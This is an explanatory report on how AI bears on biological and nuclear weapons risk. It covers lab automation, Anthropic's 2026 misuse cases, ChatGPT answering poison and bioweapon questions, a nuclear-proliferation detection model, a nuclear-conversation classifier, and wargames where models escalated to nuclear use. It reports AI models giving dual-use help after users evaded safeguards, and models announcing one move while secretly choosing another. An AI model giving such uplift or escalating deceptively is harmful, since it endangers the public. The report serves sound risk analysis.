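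But the laboratories' own staff still did the skilled work, using their own equipment and standard tests that these companies sell to many customers. Work on a dangerous virus would need special containment and would give the company good reason to ask questions. A customer of a contract laboratory also has to reveal something about the project to outsiders, which someone working alone could avoid.

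Robots would replace some of those people. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes several early systems. In one test, a language model wrote instructions for a liquid-handling robot, which assembled DNA correctly in three laboratory experiments. Another system, BioMARS, uses AI agents to control a two-armed robot that grows cells about as well as people do by hand. It can also detect some mistakes in its own procedure.

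Growing cells and assembling DNA were two of the core tasks in Active Site's trial of novices. A robot that does both reliably would remove some of the obstacles that stopped those novices, but it would still assemble the wrong DNA pieces if the user chose them.

Robots work best when the procedure is well defined and people have prepared the materials and machines. People also still have to repair breakdowns and work out what to do when an experiment fails for an unfamiliar reason. AI is beginning to do some of this troubleshooting. *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (Axios, December 2025) reported OpenAI's first demonstration that its model could contribute to new laboratory research. But in 2026 Righetti and colleagues still described AI directing experiments while humans carried them out, and treated wider automation of laboratory work as a future development.

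For now, automation probably helps organisations more than individuals. A company or a state can afford the machines, employ people to run them, and use the same equipment for thousands of experiments. A lone attacker would have to buy and maintain a robotic laboratory or persuade someone to provide access to one. This could change if remote laboratories became cheap and did little to screen customers and orders, which would make such screening more important.

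### The sceptical case since 2025

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published the fullest official statement of the sceptical case in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). The report found that AI could already help design molecules such as proteins and toxins. For making an existing pathogen more virulent or designing a virus from scratch, it described models as limited in their ability to predict disease and transmissibility. It also concluded that no available tool could design a new working virus.

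That last conclusion was partly out of date within six months, when the Stanford and Arc researchers announced their phages. They started from a natural template, so the AI arguably did not work from scratch, but AI-designed viruses were still closer than a reader of the report might have thought.

The committee's doubts about predicting how a virus affects people have held up better. They rest mostly on a shortage of data. Good datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures, according to *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a commentary on the report. Collecting data can also cost far more than training a model. Righetti and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million in 2021 and might cost as little as $50,000 today. The public collection of protein structures it learned from took decades and about $12 billion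 to build. Agents can make the programming cheaper, but they cannot deduce measurements that nobody has made.

Even so, the data shortage may not last. Companies and governments are paying for new biological data, mostly for good reasons, and AI agents could gather results that are now scattered across the appendices of published papers. Some narrow but dangerous tasks might also need less data than people expect. Righetti and colleagues think data may be a strong bottleneck but say they are uncertain.

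The sceptics' other main argument is that experiments are slow. But *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (2026) argues that biological models increasingly predict results that researchers once had to get from animal experiments, which could save a weapons programme a great deal of time. A model's predictions are least reliable for designs that differ most from its training data, and a weapon worse than any known one might have to differ a lot from that data. In the Claude study, the design stage shrank to a day or two, but every design still had to be tested.

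Since 2025, progress has been fastest where a cheap laboratory test can quickly show whether a design works. There is no comparable public result for how a new virus behaves in people, so a small group probably could not use today's tools to deliberately design a worse pandemic. A state is harder to rule out, because it could run some of the missing experiments in secret and keep the data for its own models. Even then, as Montague argues, laboratory tests may not reveal how an agent spreads in the real world.

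New datasets may therefore be a better warning sign than another record-setting result in protein design. Bettelheim and Owens report that experts are concerned about training models on data that link a virus's genes to traits such as transmissibility. A large public dataset of that kind would weaken the best remaining argument for scepticism, and nobody could withdraw it once people had copied it.

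## Misuse recorded so far

Most of the evidence on what AI could do for an attacker comes from volunteers, hired specialists and models working alone. Much less is public about what real users have tried to do with it. The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a 154-page report published on 10 September that covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Most of it concerns hacking, surveillance, fraud and other misuse, but one part describes five cases of biological research. To Anthropic's knowledge, no company had published evidence of this kind before.

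### The five biological cases

The users in all five cases were working scientists. One group planned its research at a military institute, and three other projects had state support or ties to a state laboratory. Anthropic mentions no state link in the fifth. The scientists were in places where the company does not offer Claude, so they reached it through resellers or disguised connections. Their research could have served either medicine or a weapons programme.

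| Case | Users | What Claude did | What the biology classifier did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scientists planning work at a military institute | Edited later research documents | Blocked the original request, for help with a grant application |
| 2 | A researcher with credible institutional ties | Helped with data analysis, study planning and writing | Kept the work off the stronger models |
| 3 | A laboratory with state ties | Drafted a whole grant application | Did not block it |
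| 4 | A researcher in a state-supported programme | Helped with computer-based research on toxins | Mostly did not intervene |
| 5 | A researcher in a national programme | Helped with computer-based research on toxins and with progress reports | Mostly did not intervene |

In the first case, the blocked request led investigators to a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, with ties to civilian and military institutions. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026 and informed governments and other AI companies. The operator regained access within days, and the research continued. The documents that Claude later edited suggest the research had gone beyond a funding proposal.

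Anthropic estimates that the help in the second case was "primarily clerical". That seems to understate it, because the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks and used it to design studies and decide which experiments mattered most. Anthropic argues more convincingly that the researcher had access only to its weakest class of models, which could not do expert-level biology.

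The help in the third case was more substantial. Claude Opus 5 drafted the whole application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the design of the experiments. Anthropic's classifier allowed this partly because the stated aim was to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. A grant application is only a plan, and a specialist could have written one without AI, so the laboratory's only certain gain was time.

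The classifier rarely intervened in the last two cases because Anthropic had designed it to keep novices away from known weapons with catastrophic potential. The users in these cases were trained scientists working on new compounds that might become either medicines or poisons. The toxins could not spread from person to person, so they did not pose a risk of a pandemic-scale catastrophe.

The biological cases all involved models at least a step below Fable and Mythos, the company's most capable models. The cases are therefore little evidence of what such users could do with the best AI available.

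### Weapons research or ordinary science

Anthropic claims that institutions tied to "state actors of concern" are doing significant dual-use research and routinely evade its controls to use Claude for it. It does not present the cases as evidence of an imminent biological threat, and it writes of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm."

Several news outlets described research that could help a weapons programme as research meant for one. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* reported that researchers had used AI models to develop biological weapons. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* made nearly the same claim in its first sentence and quoted Anthropic's statement about intent only near the end. Leong (2026) made the same mistake in the headline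 *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*.

Even careful reporting used some misleading words. In the New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz wrote of "several potential plots", although he also explained that Anthropic could not tell whether the research was legitimate. The headline of the Fox Business article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* also mentions Iran-linked cases, but those were separate and concerned propaganda, surveillance and American naval forces.

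Experts disagree about how suspicious the research was. Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official responsible for biological defence, read the report before its release and told Volz that it contained "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, thinks that nobody can draw that conclusion from what Anthropic published. He told the physician Céline Gounder (2026, *Anthropic report*) that all the pathogens involved are current public health problems somewhere, and that the American military also studies infectious diseases to protect its troops. To judge whether a project belonged to a weapons programme, he would want to know about the scientists' publications, funding and institution, and any other evidence that the country had such a programme.

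Koblentz has the stronger argument on the public evidence. Weber's view rests partly on his belief that Russia, China and North Korea still develop biological weapons. If he is right, research at a military institute in one of those countries deserves more suspicion, but most biology there could still be harmless. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Some had notable dual-use potential, though Gounder points out that the company did not say how many.

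The disguised connections are also weaker evidence than they seem, because any scientist in a blocked country has to get around the block to use Claude, whatever the research is for. If honest researchers and weapons developers would both do this, seeing someone do it hardly changes the odds that they are developing weapons. The researcher in the fifth case also asked Claude to keep the identity of the toxins and viral proteins vague in progress reports, which is harder to explain. That could be a sign of secret weapons work, but scientists also hide details to protect unpublished results.

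The report's chapter on conventional weapons describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write software for a guided rocket and then test-fired one. The test apparently failed, and the group returned to Claude within hours to find out why. In that case, both the purpose and the physical result are fairly clear. Anthropic describes nothing comparable in biology, such as a plan to release an agent or an attempt to turn one into a weapon.

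Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, institutions and countries, saying that identifying them could put people in danger. Combs (2026), in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, quotes a social media user who objected that the company's claims "cannot be verified". The objection is fair, even if the reason for secrecy is good. Weber and another outside expert reviewed the report, but that is a weaker check than examining the conversations behind it.

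### Institutions or novices

Taken at face value, the five cases suggest that the most visible concern today is capable institutions rather than lone novices. That would fit trial evidence that AI multiplies existing expertise. Institutions' research can be dangerous even if nobody means harm, because faster work on more dangerous pathogens creates more opportunities for accidents. Anthropic raises this possibility in the second case.

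But the cases are far from a random sample of misuse. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the company finds suspicious activity through its own detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources. It then chose the examples it considered most notable and novel for the report. A beginner whose first dangerous question triggered a classifier would be neither notable nor novel, and would probably never appear in the report. The 30-day review cannot correct for this, because it covered only state institutions.

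Public reports can miss a large group of attempts if those attempts are less likely to be published. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an institutional project has a one in ten chance of appearing in a public report, and a beginner's attempt has a one in a thousand chance. Five published institutional cases would then suggest about 50 such projects. Finding no published beginners' attempts would be compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with as many as 3,000 of them.

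The sample probably also overrepresents scientists in blocked countries. Anthropic banned the accounts in the last two cases for breaking its regional rules, not for the biology. Someone doing the same research in a country where Claude is available would not have broken those rules, and the classifier would mostly have let the work through.

A company also sees only its own platform, and no company can see how people use open-weight models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that threat activity is rarely limited to one platform, and that people may use different AI models for different parts of an operation. The platform in Anthropic's first case sent some sensitive questions to a competitor's model, so Anthropic could not see all the help the platform's users received.

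What the public learns also depends on what Anthropic chooses to publish, since no American law required it to publish anything. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, praised the company for publishing but told his followers the bad news was that its efforts were voluntary.

### Questions put to ChatGPT

Evidence from OpenAI makes it seem more likely that the absence of novices is a result of how Anthropic selected its cases. In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons. According to *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026), experts who reviewed the conversations judged some of the answers "deadly accurate", and some were simple enough for a high school student. OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities. It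 told the Journal that most of the questions were about poisons and that it refers credible real-world dangers to the police.

The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* gives more of the Journal's findings. OpenAI internally rated GPT-5 as high-risk in biology in the summer of 2025, then lowered the rating in the autumn, although employees had kept finding problematic answers after the release. Executives reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers.

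Hundreds of people out of hundreds of millions of users is roughly one in a million. Many of them may have been curious, writing fiction or testing the safeguards, so this is not a count of would-be attackers. The laboratory trials also found that an accurate answer does not mean someone can follow it successfully. But the cases do show that people outside research institutions ask such questions, and that for a time ChatGPT answered some of them. The count may also miss more careful users, since those OpenAI caught had apparently done little to hide.

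OpenAI has since said that it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026), the company provided no breakdown. The referrals could all concern threats of ordinary violence, so the total doesn't show how much biological misuse occurred. Even a yearly count of referrals by type of weapon would be more useful.

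### Police and court cases

An Indian case comes closest to a terrorist plot that involved both AI and a biological weapon. Police in Gujarat arrested a doctor and two other men in November 2025. In May 2026, according to News On AIR (2026), India's national counterterrorism agency charged the three over an alleged Islamic State-linked conspiracy to commit mass poisoning in public places with a toxin.

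An assessment circulated by WaterISAC (2025), a security information network for water utilities, states that the doctor used search engines and ChatGPT for research and was following detailed instructions from a handler. The AI's contribution therefore seems small, and may have been no greater than the search engines'. It is also unclear how far the plot had advanced. ThePrint's *Deadly recipe, unfinished plan* (2025) reports that just after the arrests, the police did not know the plan or the target and were still analysing how potent the material was.

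Other alleged misuse is further from mass killing with biological or nuclear weapons. A Californian man is suing OpenAI, claiming that his wife used ChatGPT to plan to poison him, according to Hindustan Times' *Wife used ChatGPT to try and poison husband* (2026). The allegation is unproven and involves one intended victim. Pearl also cites a New York Times report that members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram asked a chatbot about modifying motorcycles, which they then used in an attack. He thinks a good book would probably have helped them as much, in which case the chatbot gave them almost no uplift.

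None of these accounts describes an AI-assisted mass-casualty attack with a biological or nuclear weapon, which fits what McCallum said in his MI5 speech. But ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, so the absence of attacks is not strong evidence by itself that the risk is low. By the same calculation as for nuclear terrorism, four years without an attack would be compatible with a yearly chance as high as 53 percent. The difficulty of the work is a better reason to think the true chance is far lower.

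Recorded misuse can also change quickly. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) described malicious users as adding AI to "old playbooks" to work faster, without gaining new offensive abilities from its models. Eleven months later, Anthropic reported that individual hackers were using AI to run campaigns against many victims, which a year earlier would have required many skilled operators. The comparison is rough because the two companies were observing different users. Biological misuse should change more slowly because it requires materials and laboratory work. But a change there would also be harder to notice, since a biological project may have no victims until someone releases the agent, whereas victims of hacking can report it early on.

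## Obtaining a nuclear weapon with help from AI

A country that wants a nuclear weapon needs much more than knowledge of how one works. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal, Dennis lists enriched uranium or plutonium, physicists, chemists, processing plants, money, and institutions that can manage a large construction project, and he calls the list incomplete. AI could stand in for some of the specialists, but it cannot supply the uranium or plutonium.

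The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, interviewed 32 experts on nuclear security and technology for *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, a report by Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025). The report calls getting enough fissile material the most significant technological barrier to building a weapon. Uranium is common, but only a small fraction of it is the kind a weapon needs, and separating that fraction takes specialised plants. Plutonium barely exists in nature, so countries make it in reactors.

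These plants are expensive and hard to hide. Allison and Herzog (2025) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that producing fissile material creates detectable emissions or requires large, visible facilities, while the final work on a weapon can take place in small laboratories. International inspectors therefore concentrate on the material. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their civilian nuclear sites. Inspectors have made mistakes, such as largely missing a big secret programme in Iraq that came to light only in 1991.

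### What public information was worth before AI

The "Nth Country Experiment" tested how far a capable team could get with public information (National Security Archive, 2025). In the spring of 1964, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked two physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design a credible nuclear weapon from unclassified sources. A third joined them the next year, and one of the original pair later left. The physicists could communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, so that nobody would reveal a secret through a facial expression.

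The laboratory expected the project to take one year, but it took three. After the final briefing, a veteran designer told one of the physicists that their weapon would have worked, with a force of the same order as that of the Hiroshima bomb.

If three young physicists could do this with 1960s libraries and computers, AI has less to add to the design stage than people might assume. But they ranked in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates, and the same veteran doubted that just any three could have succeeded, so AI might matter more to a weaker team. The three physicists also produced only a paper design and never had to make the parts or obtain the fissile material, which the project's report identified as the main expense.

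Turning a design into a weapon has historically been slow, even for governments with excellent information. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that tacit knowledge is crucial. They wrote that if every designer retired without training a successor, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented", and anyone who wanted them again would have to repeat much of the original learning.

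*Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995) summarised MacKenzie and Spinardi's evidence for newspaper readers. In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American bomb. Soviet scientists, with Stalin's full support, still needed four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several British scientists had worked on the American bomb. Weapons designers at the two main American laboratories told MacKenzie and Spinardi that they still needed human judgement, even with their enormous computer programs.

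The Soviet case is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the delay came from producing plutonium in a country devastated by war. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this, and say that nothing in their research rules out the possibility that people prepared to take short cuts could build a crude device fairly quickly. Their cases, like the history of biological weapons programmes, mostly show how long a state takes to build reliable weapons.

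Allison and Herzog expect AI to weaken the barrier of tacit knowledge. Alexander Montgomery, a sceptic they discuss, thinks states may struggle to adopt new technologies in their nuclear programmes, as they often have before. They reply that AI is already in wide commercial use, so most states will have people who know how to use it, just as Ukraine's hobby drone racers became the core of its military drone force. This is a good answer to the worry about adoption, but it doesn't settle whether advice can replace years of practice in weapons engineering. No public experiment has tested that question in a way comparable to the laboratory trials in biology.

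### Theft and sabotage

A terrorist group could hardly build an industry to make fissile material, so it would probably have to steal some. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, examined this danger in workshops in 2025 with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, a research organisation. According to the Forum's *Research Update* (2026), the nuclear experts who took part considered the most severe outcomes to be the theft of material in a form and quantity that might be usable in a weapon, and sabotage of a nuclear facility that released a large amount of radiation. Such a release could do great harm without a nuclear explosion.

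*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Lackner and Kara, 2025), the Vienna Center's report on the discussions, divides an attack into choosing a target, planning and acquiring skills, and carrying it out. Participants generally expected AI to help most with choosing a target and planning, because both depend on gathering and interpreting information. At the most dangerous sites, someone would probably still have to get inside to complete the attack. Some participants also questioned how much of this help was new, since older software could already search large amounts of data.

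The Frontier Model Forum describes AI as a possible "accelerant" of existing threats. Because access to nuclear material is the main bottleneck, it suggests that testing and strengthening security at nuclear sites may be more useful than focusing on what AI models can do. Lackner and Kara also conclude that most of the responsibility will fall on the people who protect nuclear sites, partly because attackers can remove the safeguards from open-weight models. They add that governments may have to reconsider how much information they publish about nuclear facilities. However, people who live near a reactor have good reasons to want that information.

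The two reports draw on the same discussions, which the Frontier Model Forum funded, so they are not independent evidence. Their conclusion is also convenient for AI companies, because it means others would have to do most of the work. It is still plausible, because guards and locked vaults protect nuclear material regardless of which AI model a thief uses.

A rare public experiment supports the view that AI gives beginners limited help here. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of an unreleased frontier model by Amazon and Nemesys Insights. More than 500 people without specialist training wrote plans for imagined chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. The nuclear exercise had 135 participants and covered obtaining and moving nuclear material, not building a weapon. In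 that exercise, 44 people used only the internet, 46 had the model from the start, and 45 wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had involved AI.

The researchers found no material uplift in the nuclear or biological exercises. Experts rated the model's instruction as equal to or better than a specialist's in 26 percent of the nuclear cases, but it did not improve the plans enough to meet the researchers' threshold. A material improvement had to be statistically significant and at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for people who started with the model and for those who revised a plan with it. A small but real benefit could easily fail that test.

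The model did exceed the limit for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The developer then changed the model's training and filters, and the model no longer exceeded the limit when the test was repeated. Results differed between kinds of weapon, which is a good reason to test each kind separately. All the grades are experts' opinions of written plans, though, and nobody knows how well those opinions predict success in reality.

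### Hidden programmes run by states

Unlike a terrorist group, a state can build the industry needed to make a nuclear weapon, so the concern with states is that AI could make a secret programme faster or harder to detect. Several experts interviewed for Shaw and colleagues' report were seriously worried that AI combined with advanced manufacturing could make it easier to enrich uranium in secret. A small arsenal needs much less enrichment than a nuclear power industry does, so a secret enrichment plant could be comparatively small. The same experts also emphasised how difficult it is to create and maintain a nuclear weapons programme.

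AI could also help the people searching for such a programme. It can analyse satellite images, look for suspicious patterns in trade records and help inspectors review hours of video. Allison and Herzog mathematically modelled the race between technologies that help a state acquire nuclear weapons in secret and those that help others detect it.

They give each side a score. P is the ability of a state to avoid detection, and D is the ability of the rest of the world to detect it. The difference between them is the *Relative Advantage Index* (RAI):

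RAI = P − D

P starts at 20 and D at 50, so the index starts at −30, with detection well ahead. The scores have no natural unit. Allison and Herzog chose them to reflect the common view that secret programmes are now hard to hide.

The model then makes the two scores grow in different ways. P follows a *logistic* curve, which rises quickly at first and levels off as it approaches a ceiling, here set at 120:

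P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt))

In this formula, t is time in years and g sets the speed of growth. The reasoning is that companies continuously improve AI and manufacturing tools for commercial reasons, until physical limits slow further gains. D rises in steps because governments have tended to improve detection only after a crisis. For example, the discovery of Iraq's programme led to broader powers for IAEA inspectors. In the ordinary case, D gains five points in year three and four more in year seven.

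The index determines the chance of detecting a secret attempt. With the model's standard settings, that chance is about 98 percent when detection is ten points ahead and 12 percent when it is ten points behind. It never falls below 10 percent, because a defector or a lucky discovery could always expose a programme. Allison and Herzog set the rate of attempts at 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years. The expected number of undetected attempts is this rate multiplied by the chance of escaping detection, added up over ten years.

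The model covers three speeds of AI progress. P initially doubles about every three years in the "limited" scenario, every 25 months in the "disruptive" scenario and every seven months in the "transformative" scenario. It also includes a "moonshot" programme that improves detection earlier and by much more, with gains of 12, 10 and 10 points in years one, three and six. In a further variation, the rate of attempts can rise up to fourfold once states can see that hiding has become much easier. The table gives the chance of at least one undetected attempt within ten years.

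| AI progress | Ordinary detection | Moonshot detection | Ordinary detection, more attempts | Moonshot detection, more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 16% | Under 1% | 16% | Under 1% |
| Disruptive | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Allison and Herzog conclude that large, early investments in detection work well if AI progress is slow or moderate. If progress is very fast, they think governments would gain more by restricting the technologies that help secret programmes or by reducing states' reasons for wanting nuclear weapons.

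### What drives the model's results

The result depends mostly on when P overtakes D. In the transformative scenario with ordinary detection, this happens after about 1.1 years. Over the remaining 8.9 years, states make 0.05 attempts a year, 90 percent of which go undetected. That gives 0.4 undetected attempts, the same as in the full simulation. The moonshot delays the crossover by only about four months, so it barely changes the risk.

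In every scenario, P eventually overtakes D and hiding wins, unless governments make further improvements. P can rise to 120, but D never exceeds 59 with ordinary upgrades or 82 with the moonshot. Even the most reassuring result, the moonshot with limited AI, depends on ending the model at ten years. Under the model's formula, P would overtake D about four months later.

The assumption about growth is therefore more important than any other, and it is open to serious doubt. The seven-month doubling time comes from how fast some AI capabilities have improved. Allison and Herzog apply it to a state's whole ability to hide a nuclear programme, including its buildings, purchases and emissions. AI has kept improving very fast since they wrote, but that does not make a uranium plant twice as easy to hide every seven months. They also assume that detection improves by the same fixed steps however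 fast AI progresses, although the same AI could help analysts and inspectors. Letting D grow faster when AI grows faster could remove much of the difference between the scenarios.

Allison and Herzog also rely on judgement to estimate the number of attempts. They assume that about ten technically advanced states each have a 0.5 percent chance a year of starting a secret programme. This roughly matches the number of programmes discovered since 1991, but that count leaves out any that were never found. In the transformative scenario, assuming that more states would try if programmes were easier to hide raises the ten-year risk from 33 to 76 percent.

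The model may also underestimate the chance of detection, because each attempt faces only one chance of discovery, while real programmes take years. If outsiders had even a 10 percent chance of finding a programme in each of five years, and those chances were independent, they would find it about 41 percent of the time. The model also has no separate chance of technical failure, so a state that hides its work counts as having succeeded even if it could not make the material.

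Allison and Herzog contradict themselves about the minimum chance of detection. In one place they say that raising it from 10 to 15 percent would halve the risk when AI progress is fastest. Elsewhere they report that a change four times as large changes the risk by only about a quarter. The formula supports the smaller effect, since the share of attempts that escape detection would fall only from 90 to 85 percent. This weakens their claim that raising the minimum is one of the most effective measures.

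The index is intended as a way to organise thinking, not as a forecast. Used that way, it supports a good case for improving detection early, though its percentages deserve much less trust. A detection upgrade does little if it arrives after methods of hiding have moved far ahead.

### Testing models when the knowledge is secret

An AI company's own staff may be unable to tell whether its model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, because much of the knowledge needed to recognise a dangerous answer is classified. In biology, by contrast, a company can hire virologists and write tests based on published research.

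Anthropic's solution was to let the government do the testing. From April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons, tested Claude models in a top-secret environment. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that Anthropic believed no frontier model had been used in such an environment before. Outsiders learn little from such tests because the detailed results stay secret.

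Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that the partners then built a classifier to find worrying conversations about nuclear weapons, and that Anthropic announced it on 21 August 2025. The NNSA wrote a list of warning signs that it could legally share with Anthropic, which turned the list into a classifier and tested it on artificial prompts. The NNSA checked whether the answers were right. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 of these prompts, which the company used instead of real conversations to protect its users' privacy.

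The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms on the harmless ones, so its overall accuracy was 96.2 percent. Given these figures, nearly three quarters of the test prompts must have been harmful, whereas almost all real conversations are harmless. If the test used about 300 prompts, only around 80 were harmless. With no false alarms among 80 prompts, the true false alarm rate could still be nearly 4 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Even a much lower rate would produce many false alarms across millions of ordinary conversations.

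The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic began monitoring a share of real traffic. When nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing current events. A second system, which summarises flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught test questions from Anthropic staff who did not know it was running. These results are encouraging, but they do not show how many skilled attackers would get past the classifier, particularly if they split a project into innocent-looking questions.

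The arrangement also depends on good relations between the company and the government. In early 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over military uses of Claude. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reported in March that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with the company. A company that loses access to government experts would find it hard to replace them, because few people outside government can lawfully judge the most sensitive answers.

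### How the evidence compares with biology

Far fewer public studies measure how much AI helps with nuclear weapons than with biological ones, and Gupta and colleagues' nuclear exercise did not cover building a weapon. There are also fewer public records of nuclear misuse. Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse has categories for biological research and conventional weapons, but none for nuclear weapons. This absence is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, since a company or government might have good reasons to keep a nuclear case secret.

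The stronger reason to worry less about lone nuclear attackers is that they would have to make or steal all the fissile material for a weapon, whereas someone with a small amount of a pathogen may be able to grow more. Better advice could still save time for a state with its own nuclear industry.

Detection is also more promising for nuclear weapons than for biological ones. A secret biological laboratory can look much like a vaccine laboratory from the outside, while producing fissile material requires distinctive equipment and often leaves physical traces. AI that combines satellite images, trade records and sensor readings therefore has more signs to look for. But it can analyse only what governments and inspectors collect, and Allison and Herzog warn that slow approval and concerns about sovereignty and commercial secrecy can leave promising tools unused for years.

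## AI and the use of existing nuclear arsenals

A government that already has nuclear weapons only has to decide to use them. It doesn't need fissile material, a design or a hidden plant. The largest nuclear danger of the transition may therefore come from existing arsenals rather than from new actors acquiring weapons. AI could make the use of these arsenals more likely by giving leaders bad advice in a crisis, or by making them doubt that their own weapons would survive an attack. States might also fight over AI itself.

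### AI advice in a crisis

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, says in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos." But he adds that AI already supports military decisions and can shape what human strategists discuss.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) studied how models reason in a nuclear crisis. In 21 games totaling 329 turns, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers that loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, both players announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

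The models readily made nuclear threats, but the threats seldom worked. Opponents de-escalated only a quarter of the time after a nuclear-level action. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved some concession, even when it was losing. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached the level that Payne counts as tactical nuclear use (strikes on military targets, short of all-out war) 17 percent of the time, but in games with a deadline it did so every time.

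Press accounts give different meanings to the study's best-known figure, 95 percent. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* first says that the models launched nuclear strikes in 95 percent of scenarios, then that 95 percent of games involved nuclear "signalling", meaning threats and displays. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) refers to signalling in its headline and mentions tactical nuclear use further down.

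Both figures come from the paper. Both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95 percent of the games, or 20 of 21, and at least one side also reached Payne's threshold for tactical use in 95 percent. The reports of tactical use follow the paper, but the category is too broad, because it covers everything from a limited strike upwards, including two higher options that are only threats against cities. Payne mentions three cases in which a model made such a threat before either side had used a nuclear weapon. Even if those were three separate games in which no weapon was ever used, at least one weapon would still have been used in 17 of the 21 games, or 81 percent.

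All-out nuclear war was much rarer, occurring three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. The other two cases came from a rule that simulated accidents by giving each nuclear-level action a 5 to 15 percent chance of becoming one to three steps more severe. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one case and several tactical strikes in the other, and the rule turned both into attacks on cities.

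### Whether the rules rewarded escalation

Payne's game measured success as territory, and the player who chose the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the difference in aggression. Nuclear weapons gained extra ground against conventional forces. Threats against cities counted in full only after someone had used a nuclear weapon, so the scoring favoured actual use over threats. Some of the instructions also encouraged use. In one scenario, both players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive, while whoever hesitated faced annihilation.

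The models could not see the numerical values of their options, but they could see who was gaining ground. GPT-5.2 played four games without a deadline against the other models and lost them all because of its restraint. A real leader who escalated might also gain ground, but would have to consider the deaths, which the scoring left out.

Payne's best reply is that the same rules produced very different play. When GPT-5.2 played against itself without a deadline, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond signalling. The rules therefore cannot fully explain how the models played, though they may still explain why escalation was so high overall.

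*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a small test of this at the Livermore weapons laboratory. The AI players set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of picking from a menu. They found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received extra tactical weapons. When League and Dawson gave that side the explicit aim of settling the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they say they cannot tell which difference from Payne's game mattered.

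Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, put more of the blame on the models' training data. Published writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. Officials' private doubts rarely reach the training data. This explanation could also be true, since a model trained on such texts may need only a goal and a deadline to start reasoning in terms of threats and resolve.

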